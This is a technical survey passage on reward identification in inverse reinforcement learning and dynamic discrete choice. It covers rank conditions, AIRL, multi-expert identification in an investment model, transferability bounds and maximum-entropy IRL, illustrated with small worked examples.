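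**Proof.** Suppose Xv = 0. Then φ(s,a)ᵀv = φ(s,a₀)ᵀv = 0 for every state and action, so the feature combination is zero now and in every future period, and Zv = 0. Conversely, suppose Zv = 0. By the previous theorem, φ(s,a)ᵀv = f(s) − βE[f(s′)|s,a]. The left side is zero at the anchor, so f = 0, as we saw after the rank theorem. Then φ(s,a)ᵀv = 0 for every state and action, and Xv = 0.

An analyst whose anchor has zero features can therefore check the simpler matrix X, even when estimating θ directly from dynamic choices.

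Without full coverage, the data can contain information about a reward weight even when X does not. Suppose the only reward is θ for leaving the kitchen, and the data cover only the cat's choices in the hall. The feature contrast in the hall is zero, so X contains no information about θ. But expecting a reward for leaving the kitchen gives the cat more reason to enter it. At β = 0.5, the cat leaves the hall with probability 0.5 when θ = 0 and 0.569 when θ = 1. An estimator that solves the whole model for each θ could use this difference to recover the weight.

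### Estimation from conditional choice probabilities

The equation w = Zθ can also be used to estimate θ. The analyst estimates the choice and transition probabilities by counting, computes M and η, and then fits θ. The fit can be done by least-squares regression of w on Z, or by maximizing an ordinary softmax likelihood with z(s,a) as the features and the discounted entropy term added to each action's value as a known quantity.

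This approach grew out of Hotz and Miller's inversion result. The analyst solves for the discounted totals only once, unlike in Rust's nested method. Later versions, by Aguirregabiria and Mira, alternate between updating the choice probabilities and the values.

Kang presents the version with an anchor action. In that version, the analyst can approximate V by simulating the path on which the agent always takes the anchor action. Kang warns that drawing actions from the observed policy would solve a different equation. The totals in Z, however, require the observed policy, because M and η describe what happens if the agent continues to behave as observed.

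The simulation takes less computation but is more sensitive to sampling error. Kang points out that it needs estimated transition probabilities, whose errors accumulate over roughly 1/(1 − β) steps, or about 10,000 months at Rust's β of 0.9999. If the state consists of many continuous variables, estimating the transitions well can require an impractical amount of data.

Kang describes two methods by Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019) that avoid modelling the transitions. Both learn the discounted totals from observed pairs of successive states. One updates a linear approximation, and the other repeatedly fits a regression using the previous estimate. The linear method is stable when the states in the data occur as often as they would in the long run under the policy being evaluated. A long record of the agent's behaviour meets this condition for the totals in Z, but not generally for the anchor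 version, which evaluates a policy the agent did not follow.

### One free reward per state

Now drop the features and let the reward be any function of the state. This is a linear model with one weight per state, so the theorem on Z applies. A change v(s) in the reward leaves behaviour the same if and only if

v(s) = f(s) − βE[f(s′)|s,a] for every action a

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected value of f at the next state can't either. If P_a is the transition matrix of action a, this means

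(P_a − P_{a₀})f = 0 for every a

Constant functions always satisfy this. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is therefore determined up to a constant if and only if no other functions do, that is, if the matrix formed by stacking all the differences P_a − P_{a₀} has rank |S| − 1. For the cat, the stacked rows are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which have rank 1, as required with two states. If both actions led to the same room, the rank would be zero and the cat's choices would contain no information about which room it preferred.

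Unlike a zero anchor, the assumption of a state-only reward can conflict with the choices. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward exists if and only if some function V satisfies

log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = β{E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,a₀]}

for every state and action. In a two-state problem with stay and switch, the right side for switching is β{V(H) − V(L)} in L and minus that in H, so the two log-odds must sum to zero. The tenant's are −1.959 and −0.041. They sum to −2, which is also the sum of her true reward contrasts, so no state-only reward can explain her behaviour.

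When no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution for V, which makes the recovered reward depend as little as possible on the action. For the tenant, this gives a reward contrast of −1 in both states, while the true contrasts are −1.5 and −0.5. This reward still reproduces her choices perfectly, as does the reward built from any V.

If transitions are deterministic, the rank condition has a graphical version. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, depending on the action. Each row of the stacked matrix then requires f to be equal at two linked states. If chains of links connect all the states, f must be constant and the reward is determined up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary for identification, and extend the result to random transitions when the number of linearly independent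 actions at each state equals the number of possible next states.

Suppose, for example, that an agent always moves from a morning state to an evening state and back. Morning states are then never linked to evening states. With β = 0.5, adding 1 to the reward of every morning state and subtracting 2 from the reward of every evening state doesn't change any of the agent's choices. The following evening's loss of 2, discounted to 1, cancels each morning's gain of 1.

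When transitions are random, linking all the states does not guarantee that the rewards are determined up to a constant. Suppose that, from any of three states A, B and C, one action always leads to B and the other leads to A or C with equal probability. All three states are linked, but each row of the stacked matrix is a multiple of (½, −1, ½), so the rank is 1 instead of 2. Rewards of −1 in A, 0 in B and 1 in C make the two actions equally good, so the agent picks each half the time, just as it would if every reward were zero.

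An analyst could easily miss this failure. If the estimated chances of reaching A from two of the states were 0.48 and 0.51 instead of exactly 0.5, the estimated matrix would have rank 2, and the calculation would return a reward determined almost entirely by sampling error.

A known end date provides another way to identify rewards. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies which decision processes allow identification. According to Cao and colleagues, its result covers deterministic problems that end after a fixed number of periods, with the same reward function in each period and no reward after the end. In the last period there are no future rewards, so the log-odds are reward contrasts. One level per state remains unknown, and earlier choices can reveal these levels because they affect which states the agent visits.

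Cao and colleagues extend this to random transitions and a known final reward. In the deterministic case, if the agent can remain in its starting state and can reach every state within d steps, d + 1 periods are enough, or two hours for the cat. Choices in the second hour reveal the contrasts in both rooms, and the choice in the first hour then reveals the difference in level between the rooms. This works even if the reward depends on the action. Observing the same preferences in a second environment can also identify such rewards.

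### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

For large problems with unknown transitions, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm around state-only rewards. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a policy to imitate the expert and a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's transitions from the policy's. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the expert is

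D(s,a,s′) = exp F(s,a,s′) / {exp F(s,a,s′) + π(a|s)}

where F(s,a,s′) = g(s) + βu(s′) − u(s)

The function g is meant to become the reward, and u to absorb any shaping. The algorithm alternates between improving the discriminator and the policy. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to F − log π(a|s), so the policy maximises the total of F plus an entropy bonus.

At an exact optimum, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator's best output is D = ½ for every transition. This requires exp F = π(a|s), so F equals the log of the expert's choice probability. Kang stresses that Hotz and Miller extract the same information from observed choices. AIRL recovers the reward only if there is just one way, up to constants, to split log π into g and u.

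For the cat, log π is −0.474 for the action that leads to the kitchen and −0.974 for the action that leads to the hall. In the kitchen, the equations are

staying: g(H) + 0.5u(H) − u(H) = −0.474

switching: g(H) + 0.5u(L) − u(H) = −0.974

Subtracting them gives u(H) − u(L) = 1. If we set u(L) = 0, then g(H) = 0.026, and the equation for staying in the hall gives g(L) = −0.974. So g(H) − g(L) = 1, and AIRL recovers the cat's rewards up to a constant.

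The general proof is similar. With a state-only reward r(s) and a deterministic next state T(s,a), log π(a|s) equals r(s) + βV(T(s,a)) − V(s). Setting this equal to F and writing Δ = u − V gives

g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − βΔ(T(s,a)) for every action

So Δ must have the same value at every state that can follow s. If these equalities connect all the states, Δ is a constant c, and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − β)c.

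The argument fails if g can depend on the action, because g(s,a) = log π(a|s) + u(s) − βu(T(s,a)) then satisfies the equation exactly for any function u. With u = 0, the learned reward is log π. The tenant's true reward depends on the action, and as a result no state-only g can satisfy D = ½ everywhere.

Random transitions cause two problems, which EconIRL's *IRL Identification Boundaries* separates. The first is that F depends on which next state occurs, but log π(a|s) does not. Suppose the kitchen door sticks one time in five, so a cat trying to switch rooms sometimes stays where it is. Switching can then lead to either room, and F can equal log π for both outcomes only if u(H) = u(L). But then F would be the same for staying and switching, which the cat chooses with different probabilities, so no g and u reach the exact optimum.

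Some later variants of AIRL remove this problem by replacing u(s′) with its expected value. The remaining problem is that Δ only needs to have the same expected value after every action, so the rank condition of Cao and colleagues applies again. The sticking door satisfies this condition, but the gamble between A and C does not.

Fu and colleagues restrict their claim that AIRL's g recovers the true reward to deterministic environments, but they also state a more general theorem, that any state-only reward which reproduces the optimal policy is correct up to a constant if the states are linked. In the proof, they infer from equal expected values that the values are equal at every possible next state, and the gamble is a counterexample to that step. *f-IRL* (2020), a later method that matches how often the expert visits each state, uses the same linking condition. The gamble is a counterexample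 there too, because two rewards that produce the same policy also produce the same visit frequencies.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the linking condition with rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the transition matrix averaged over the policy's actions. But averaging removes the differences between actions, which contain the information about a state-only reward. If the agent has two actions with identical effects and can get from any state to any other, the proposed condition holds, but the agent picks each action half the time whatever the rewards are.

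The condition isn't necessary either. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states. The agent never leaves two of them, and from the third it moves to each state with probability one third. P − I has rank 1, so they conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward. But if those probabilities come from three actions that each lead to a different state with certainty, the stacked differences have rank 2 and the reward is determined up to a constant.

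Training must also reach the exact optimum. Otherwise F partly reflects the current policy and the limits of the discriminator, and the proof does not apply to g. The policy's objective also affects the recovered reward. Zhang and colleagues show that training the policy with soft actor-critic, which maximises reward plus entropy, leaves an extra entropy term in the recovered reward because the expert in their analysis maximises reward alone. The term cancels if the expert is softmax and gives entropy the same weight as the learner does.

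Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state gave a reward. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal after the transitions changed. With an action-dependent g, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and a policy trained on it did little better than random under the new transitions. The proof assumes deterministic transitions, so it does not cover randomly drawn transition matrices. Such matrices would normally satisfy the rank condition, though, because the three action differences give 48 rows and the condition requires a rank of only 15.

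In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and then two of its legs were disabled and shrunk. On the altered robot, a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130, while a policy copied directly from the original robot scored −59. Training on the true reward scored 316, so the learned reward transferred only partly. Restricting the reward to the state can also reduce performance when the robot doesn't change. On a different simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with an action-dependent reward and 892 with a state-only one.

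## An investment model observed in two environments

A firm's profit depends on its investment as well as its capital and productivity, so a state-only reward isn't suitable. To anchor the reward, the analyst would already have to know the profit from one investment rate in every state. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the anchor with a second expert who has the same reward function but faces different transition probabilities or has a different discount factor.

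The idea of observing the same preferences in several environments goes back to Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They separate two reasons why behaviour may not determine a reward. Some rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, an ambiguity they regard as superficial. Others would lead to different behaviour in some environment where the observer has not yet watched the agent. An observer who can choose any environments needs on the order of log(d/ε) of them to determine a reward on d states to within ε. Cao and colleagues note that this determines a state-only reward up to scale and a constant. For softmax agents, they find that two environments are typically enough to determine such a reward up to a constant, including its scale.

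### Two expressions for the same reward

Let π¹ and π² be the two policies, and V¹ and V² the two value functions. The formula that expresses a reward through a policy and its value function now applies twice:

r(s,a) = log π¹(a|s) + V¹(s) − β₁E¹[V¹(s′)|s,a]

r(s,a) = log π²(a|s) + V²(s) − β₂E²[V²(s′)|s,a]

Equating the right-hand sides eliminates the reward. If P¹_a and P²_a are the transition matrices of action a in the two environments, then for every action

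(I − β₁P¹_a)V¹ − (I − β₂P²_a)V² = log π²_a − log π¹_a

These are |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknown values. Their coefficient matrix B has rank at most 2|S| − 1, because the equations still hold if we add 1/(1 − β₁) to every entry of V¹ and 1/(1 − β₂) to every entry of V². This adds 1 to every reward, which does not change the agent's choices.

**Theorem.** The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if B has rank 2|S| − 1.

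**Proof.** If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the change just described is the only free direction. The equations then determine V¹ up to a constant, and the first formula gives r up to a constant. If the rank is lower, B has a null vector (f, g) in another direction, and adding it to (V¹, V²) changes the reward by f(s) − β₁E¹[f(s′)|s,a]. If this change were a constant c, f would equal c/(1 − β₁) and g would equal c/(1 − β₂) everywhere, so (f, g) would lie in the first direction. The reward therefore changes by more than a constant.

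The analyst fails to detect a change in reward only if the change is a shaping term in both environments. Cao and colleagues had already proved that two experts suffice under an equivalent condition, but they stated it as a requirement on all pairs of functions. Rolland and colleagues restated it as a rank condition that a computer can check.

The tenant provides a small example. Suppose the analyst observes her both before and after the law that lets tenants carry their old rent to a new flat. With β = 0.5 in both periods, the equations for staying in L, staying in H, switching from L and switching from H give

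B = [[0.5, 0, −0.5, 0], [0, 0.5, 0, −0.5], [1, −0.5, −0.5, 0], [−0.5, 1, 0, −0.5]]

The rank is 2·2 − 1 = 3. Her chance of switching in L rises from 0.124 to 0.182 under the new law, so the right-hand sides of the first and third equations are −0.069 and 0.390. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives 0.5{V¹(L) − V¹(H)} = 0.459, so V¹(L) exceeds V¹(H) by 0.918. If we set V¹(H) = 0, the reward of staying is 0.327 in L and −0.673 in H, and the reward of switching is −1.173 in both. Every reward is 0.673 too low, but the analyst recovers the correct contrasts, −1.5 and −0.5, without assuming anything about the reward of staying.

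A different discount factor can take the place of different transitions. If the transition matrices are the same, a null vector (f, g) satisfies

f − g = P_a(β₁f − β₂g) for every action a

As with state-only rewards, every difference P_a − P_{a₀} must therefore map β₁f − β₂g to zero. If the rank condition for state-only rewards holds, β₁f − β₂g equals some constant c, and f − g equals the same constant. With β₁ ≠ β₂, f and g are then both constant, so the reward is determined up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues show that the condition is also necessary here.

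### Testing the rank and recovering the reward

The algorithm of Rolland and colleagues builds B from the transition matrices and discount factors, computes its rank, and stops if the rank is below 2|S| − 1. Otherwise, it solves the normal equations for V¹ and V² and substitutes V¹ into the reward formula.

The published pseudocode needs correcting because it inverts BᵀB, which has no inverse even when the test succeeds, since the reward is determined only up to an added constant. The analyst can instead use the pseudoinverse or fix one value at zero. The pseudoinverse gives the minimum-norm solution, which is harmless here because that choice affects only the constant.

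The pseudocode also reverses the signs of the two value terms in the reward formula. For the tenant, the reversed formula gives contrasts of −2.42 and 0.42. This reward still reproduces her behaviour before the law perfectly, as it would with any function in place of V¹. The analyst finds the error only by also checking the reward against her behaviour after the law.

Rolland and colleagues first tried random transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions, which give 90 equations in 36 unknowns. The rank was 35, as identification requires, for all 100 random seeds. They then used a ten-by-ten grid in which an agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, and otherwise moves to a random neighbouring cell. The reward depended on the action as well as the state, with penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left.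 The algorithm recovered this reward up to a constant, and did so again when the two experts faced the same transitions and differed only in their discount factors.

### Adding linear features

A linear reward adds the d weights in θ to the unknowns and another |S||A| equations, which require the weighted features to equal the reward implied by the first expert:

(I − β₁P¹_a)V¹ − Φ_aθ = −log π¹_a for every action a

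Here Φ_a has one row of features per state, and the enlarged matrix has 2|S| + d columns. Rolland and colleagues assume that the features are linearly independent, meaning that no nonzero weight vector gives a reward of zero everywhere. If some combination of the features is a constant reward, the largest possible rank is 2|S| + d − 1, and a matrix of that rank identifies the reward up to a constant. If no combination is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d identifies the reward exactly.

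A null vector of this larger matrix consists of f, g and a change v in the weights such that φ(s,a)ᵀv is a shaping term in both environments. With full coverage, an analyst can therefore run the same check by stacking the two environments' dynamic contrast matrices Z. A vector v is in the null space of the stack exactly when it is in the null space of each matrix. With 400 states and three features, the stack has three columns instead of 803.

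Dropping the columns for V² and the equations that compare the two experts shows when one expert is enough. The remaining matrix has |S| + d columns, and it has full column rank exactly when Z does. The tenant's two weights satisfied this condition, so the analyst who trusted the linear form didn't need to observe her under the new law.

### A firm that cannot control its productivity

The main application is a model of corporate investment from Strebulaev and Whited. A firm's state consists of its capital k and its productivity z. The firm chooses an investment rate a, and its capital in the next period is

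k′ = (1 − δ)k + ak

where δ is the depreciation rate. Productivity follows ln z′ = ρ ln z + ε, where ε is a normally distributed shock that the firm can't influence. Rolland and colleagues allow 20 values of capital, 20 of productivity and 20 investment rates. They observe two firms whose productivity shocks have scale 0.02 and 0.04. This gives 8,000 equations in 800 unknowns, but B has rank 552, well short of the required 799.

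Productivity is what Rolland and colleagues call an exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its current value. Suppose the firm received a bonus u(z) each period that depended only on its productivity. The firm cannot affect its current or future productivity, so the bonus would add the same amount to the value of every plan. The firm would behave as before, and so would any other firm with the same reward, even one whose productivity evolved differently. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state contains an exogenous variable, no number of experts is enough to identify an unrestricted reward up to a constant.

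The 20 productivity levels account for 20 of the 248 free directions. The firms also have the same discount factor and the same law for capital, so h(k) − βE[h(k′)|k,a] is a shaping term in both environments for any function h. These terms add 19 more directions, since the constant is already counted. Changing the size of the productivity shocks can't remove any of these 39 directions, so the rank can't exceed 761. The other 209 free directions involve capital and productivity jointly.

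Rolland and colleagues then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of three features that an analyst could find in company accounts:

- output, z(k′)^0.55
- capital left after depreciation, (1 − δ)k
- investment, ak

The true weights are (1, 1, −1). No nonzero combination of these features depends on productivity alone, so the linear form rules out the bonus u(z). If z were added as a fourth feature, its weight could not be recovered, because it would have no effect on behaviour. With the three features, Rolland and colleagues report a rank of 803 = 2·400 + 3 and recover the weights exactly.

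But the features do not rule out every shaping term in capital. Taking h(k) = k gives

k − βk′ = {1/(1 − δ) − β}(1 − δ)k − β(ak)

The right side is a combination of the second and third features. Adding it to the reward pays the firm 1 for each unit of capital it has now and charges it β for each unit it carries into the next period. The discounted payments and charges cancel, except for the payment on the initial capital, which the firm can't change. For example, with δ = 0.1 and β = 0.95, the weights (1, 1.161, −1.95) would produce the same behaviour as (1, 1, −1) in both environments, although they make investment look almost twice as expensive.

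So if capital followed its stated law exactly, the rank could be at most 802. The reported 803 must come from the grid's approximation of that law, presumably because the computer rounds next period's capital to one of the 20 values or clips it at the edge of the grid. The weights are then unique in the discretised problem because of this approximation rather than the firm's economics.

For the exact law, k − βk′ and its multiples are the only combinations of the three features that are shaping terms, even in a single environment. One firm's choices therefore determine the weight on output. For the other two weights, they determine only

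θ₃ + β(1 − δ)(θ₂ − θ₃)

This is the net gain from carrying one more unit of capital into the next period, apart from its effect on output. Observing a second firm that differs only in its productivity shocks gives no more information about the weights, but observing one with a different discount factor would make them unique, because k − β₁k′ is not a shaping term for a firm that discounts at β₂.

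### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

Predicting what an expert would do in a third environment requires less than identifying the reward. Every change in reward that is a shaping term in both of the first two environments must also be a shaping term in the third.

Let B₁₂ be the matrix for the first two experts. Let B₁₂₃ be the larger matrix that includes a third expert's |S| unknown values and the equations comparing that expert with the first. Rolland and colleagues prove that the prediction is correct for every reward that fits if and only if

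rank(B₁₂₃) − |S| = rank(B₁₂)

Observing the first two experts leaves 2|S| − rank(B₁₂) free directions, and also observing the third would leave 3|S| − rank(B₁₂₃). The condition makes these two numbers equal. The analyst can therefore predict the third expert's behaviour if and only if observing it would add no information about the reward. The test requires the third environment's transitions and discount factor, but no data on the expert's choices there.

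The two firms pass this test for a third firm whose productivity shocks have scale 0.6, even without features, when the rank is only 552. An unrestricted reward that fits the first two firms therefore gives the correct policy for the third.

In a windy version of the grid, the state also includes one of four wind directions, which gives 400 states, and the wind pushes the agent one extra step. Each period's wind is an independent draw, so it is exogenous and the reward is never identified. The experts face different wind probabilities. Each of the first four narrows the set of possible rewards, but a fifth doesn't narrow it further. Four experts are enough to predict behaviour under any new wind probabilities.

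Rolland and colleagues conjecture that this number is linked to the number of wind directions. There is good reason to expect this. Four linearly independent sets of wind probabilities generally leave only shaping terms built from functions of the form h(position) + u(wind), plus constants. The expected value of u at the next step doesn't depend on the agent's action, and h doesn't involve the wind. These terms therefore remain shaping terms, up to a constant, for any wind probabilities.

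Observing two experts in the same environment with different discount factors is sometimes enough to predict behaviour at any third discount factor. A sufficient condition is that one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, so that taking this action before or after any other has the same effect. Moves on a grid nearly satisfy this, since going up and then right leads to the same cell as going right and then up, except at the edges. The prediction still worked on the windy grid. Without the condition, the prediction can fail, and Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions in which the two sides of the rank test are 5 and 4.

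*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a similar goal for games. The aim is to find a reward under which a player responds to an opponent approximately as it would under the true reward.

### When a full rank is not enough

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the transition matrices, and a tiny error can raise the rank of B. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a margin. Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the largest factor by which the error can stretch a vector. The estimated B then differs from the true B by at most ε√(2|A|) max(β₁, β₂). No singular value can change by more than this amount, so the true matrix has rank 2|S| − 1 if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix satisfies

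σ > ε√(2|A|) max(β₁, β₂)

The smallest singular value is zero because of the constant. The tenant's matrix has singular values 1.707, 1, 0.293 and 0. With two actions and β = 0.5, the right side equals ε, so the conclusion holds if ε is below 0.293. This allows an error of up to 14 percentage points in every transition probability.

Larger problems need much more data. Rolland and colleagues show that the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but their bound also grows in proportion to the number of states. With 100 states and four actions, guaranteeing ε = 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 4.5 million observed transitions per action.

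If the model passes this test, the reward is unique given the true policies, but an estimate from a finite record of choices may still be inaccurate. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest, because when it is large, small errors in the policies can cause large errors in the reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which two opposite rewards produce almost the same behavior. An agent with β = 0.9 earns 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, it goes to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount b. The rank condition holds for any b above zero, but at b = 0.01 the agent takes that action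 with probability 0.498, and it would take it with probability 0.502 if its reward had the opposite sign. An analyst would need tens of thousands of choices in that state to tell the two rewards apart.

Suppose the analyst picks the reversed reward and uses it in a third environment, where the agent can remain in state 0 or move permanently to state 1. The resulting policy mostly stays in the wrong state, and its value under the true reward is 4.81 below the optimum of about 16.2, averaged over the two starting states. (The paper's main text defines the third environment with the wrong state in its transition rule, but the reported loss matches this version.)

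Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. The shaping terms of each environment form a subspace, and both subspaces contain the constants, so the first of the principal angles between them is always zero. The second principal angle is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. If each expert's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times

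ε̂ / sin²(ω/2)

where ω is the second principal angle. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times larger. For softmax agents, the constant can be very large, because it grows exponentially with 1/(1 − β).

They tested this on another windy grid, with one expert facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the recovered reward was then closer to the true one. It also worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind and the effects of the actions rearranged.

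A single expert can be enough if the new environment is close to the old one, meaning that the largest principal angle between the two environments is small, so their shaping terms almost coincide.

### Choosing which environments to observe

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) studies which environments an analyst should pick. It shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave a reward ambiguous in others, depending on which feature differences the possible trajectories span. In its example, a reward taught in one of two environments works in both, but a reward taught only in the other may not. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a single expert and narrows the set of possible rewards by assuming that the true reward is sparse or has low rank.

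Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the analyst choose the next environment after each round of demonstrations. They assume a linear reward and measure how informative an environment is by how sharply the optimal value curves as θ changes. The curvature is zero in the directions of θ that demonstrations there cannot reveal. The method first cycles through all the environments, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about directions that are still poorly estimated.

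Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on the number of directions that the environments can together reveal, not on the number of environments. If behaviour in another environment depends on a direction that none of the available environments reveals, a further error can remain there, and more demonstrations from the available environments can't reduce it.

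In one experiment, each method learned a reward from 100 demonstrations drawn from a set of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions, and the learned rewards were tested in 1,000 new environments. When the ten environments differed from each other to varying degrees, the worst loss was 0.244 for a method that observed only one of them and 0.196 for one that cycled through all ten. It was 0.136 for the two-phase method and 0.126 for the method that chose environments actively from the start. When all ten were about equally different from each other, active choice had only a small advantage over cycling.

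Another experiment used 100 mazes with up to three rewarded goals. Choosing mazes actively from the start took 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. This method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert moves at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

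## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on finite data

Most of the rank conditions so far describe what unlimited data would determine. In practice the data are finite, and machine-learning researchers often fit a linear reward to them by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which grew out of feature matching.

### Matching feature totals

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) studies how a computer can learn tasks such as highway driving when the relevant features are known but their weights are not. If the reward is linear in the features with weights θ, a policy π has value θᵀμ(π), where μ(π) contains the expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner's totals are within ε of the expert's, the values of the two policies differ by at most ε for every θ of length at most 1. The learner can therefore come within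 ε of the expert's performance without knowing the expert's weights.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds a collection of policies. Each round finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, then adds an optimal policy for those weights. Once the margin is at most ε, some random mixture of the policies has totals within ε of the expert's. The algorithm chooses the weights only to separate the expert from the earlier policies, and they say that it does not necessarily recover the true reward.

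The expert's totals are averages over recorded trajectories, so they contain sampling error. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a grid with 64 features and β = 0.99. Their bound implies that about 10 million trajectories would be enough on this grid to come within 1 per cent of the largest possible total reward, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound applies to performance, and no number of trajectories guarantees that the recovered weights are correct.

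Matching the totals may not even settle the policy. Take the traveller who chooses between staying home (0, 0), the bus (2, 1) and the slow taxi (4, 2). With weights (−0.5, −0.2), she averages 6.9 minutes of travel and 35 cents an evening. All three of these policies match both averages:

| Policy | Home | Bus | Slow taxi | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes the taxi | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0 | 0.65 |
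| Never takes the bus | 0.827 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.46 |
| Softmax | 0.718 | 0.216 | 0.065 | 0.75 |

### Choosing the policy with the most entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, choose the policy that matches the agent's feature totals and has the highest causal entropy, the expected total of −log π(a|s) over time. They prove that this policy minimises the worst-case log-loss in predicting the agent's actions when only the feature totals and the transitions are known.

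To find the policy, attach a multiplier to each matching constraint and collect the multipliers in a vector θ. For a given θ, the problem is to maximise

entropy of π + θᵀ{μ(π) − μ_E}

where μ_E contains the expert's totals. This is the problem of an agent with reward φ(s,a)ᵀθ and an entropy bonus, so the solution is the softmax policy from the soft Bellman equation. The multipliers are the reward weights.

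This also explains why the method can determine the policy without determining θ. A multiplier is unique only if the other constraints don't already imply its constraint. In the traffic example, cost is always half of travel time, so matching the average of one also matches the average of the other. The maximum-entropy policy is the last one in the table, but every θ with 2θ₁ + θ₂ = −1.2 generates it.

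In a dynamic problem, a constraint is redundant when some combination of features φ(s,a)ᵀv has the same total under every policy. Shaping terms have this property because they change the value of every policy by the same amount. Conversely, if a combination has this property, no action can be better than another in any state the agent can reach, so the combination is a shaping term on those states. If the agent can reach every state, the redundant directions v therefore form the null space of the dynamic contrast matrix Z.

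The entropy principle breaks ties between policies, but it does not distinguish between rewards that generate the same policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead describe it as a way to break ties between reward functions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which extends the method to large populations of interacting agents, more accurately describes it as selecting a policy and recovering the reward implicitly.

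Matching more features doesn't help with these ties. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) matches how often the expert takes each action in each state, which determines the policy in every state the expert visits. According to EconIRL, GAIL's discriminator learns the ratio of the expert's visit frequencies to the learner's. When the frequencies match perfectly, this ratio is 1 everywhere, whatever the reward.

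An earlier version of the method, from 2008, maximised the entropy of whole trajectories. Gleave and Toyer show that this entropy includes that of the transitions as well as that of the actions, so the method favours actions with uncertain outcomes. If a kitchen door sticks one time in five, trying it earns a bonus of 0.5 just because the outcome is uncertain. Cao and colleagues argue that the trajectory version implicitly treats the agent as short-sighted. But Gleave and Toyer prove that, with deterministic transitions and no discounting, it gives the same trajectory probabilities as the soft Bellman equation, whose agent plans ahead.

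Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal version on five noisy attempts to hover a simulated helicopter. No cost function made these flights optimal, and a method that searched for one performed poorly. The optimal controller for the maximum-entropy cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, which is a guarantee of performance like Abbeel and Ng's.

### The gradient of the likelihood

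The same weights maximise a likelihood. Weight the log-probability of the choice at time t by βᵗ and add up over time. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), substituting the soft Bellman equation makes each later V cancel, leaving

ℓ(θ) = θᵀμ_E − V_θ(s₀)

for a fixed starting state s₀. The derivative of V_θ(s₀) is the vector of feature totals that the model predicts, so

∇ℓ(θ) = μ_E − μ(π_θ)

The gradient is the expert's discounted feature totals minus the model's. If the cat that chooses between a hall and a kitchen starts in the kitchen and β = 0.5, the model's discounted total of kitchen hours is 1 + 1/(1 + e^(−θ/2)). The cat's total is 1.622. At θ = 0 the model's total is 1.5, so the gradient is 0.122, and θ rises until the totals match at θ = 1.

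Gleave and Toyer point out that the cancellation is exact only if the recorded transitions occur with their true frequencies, which a finite record does not guarantee. Suppose an observer records ten two-hour evenings with the sticking door, each starting in the hall. The cat tries the door on nine evenings and, by luck, the door never sticks, so the cat spends the second hour in the kitchen on all nine. Even a cat that always tried would succeed on only eight evenings in ten on average, so no θ can match the recorded total, and gradient ascent never stops.

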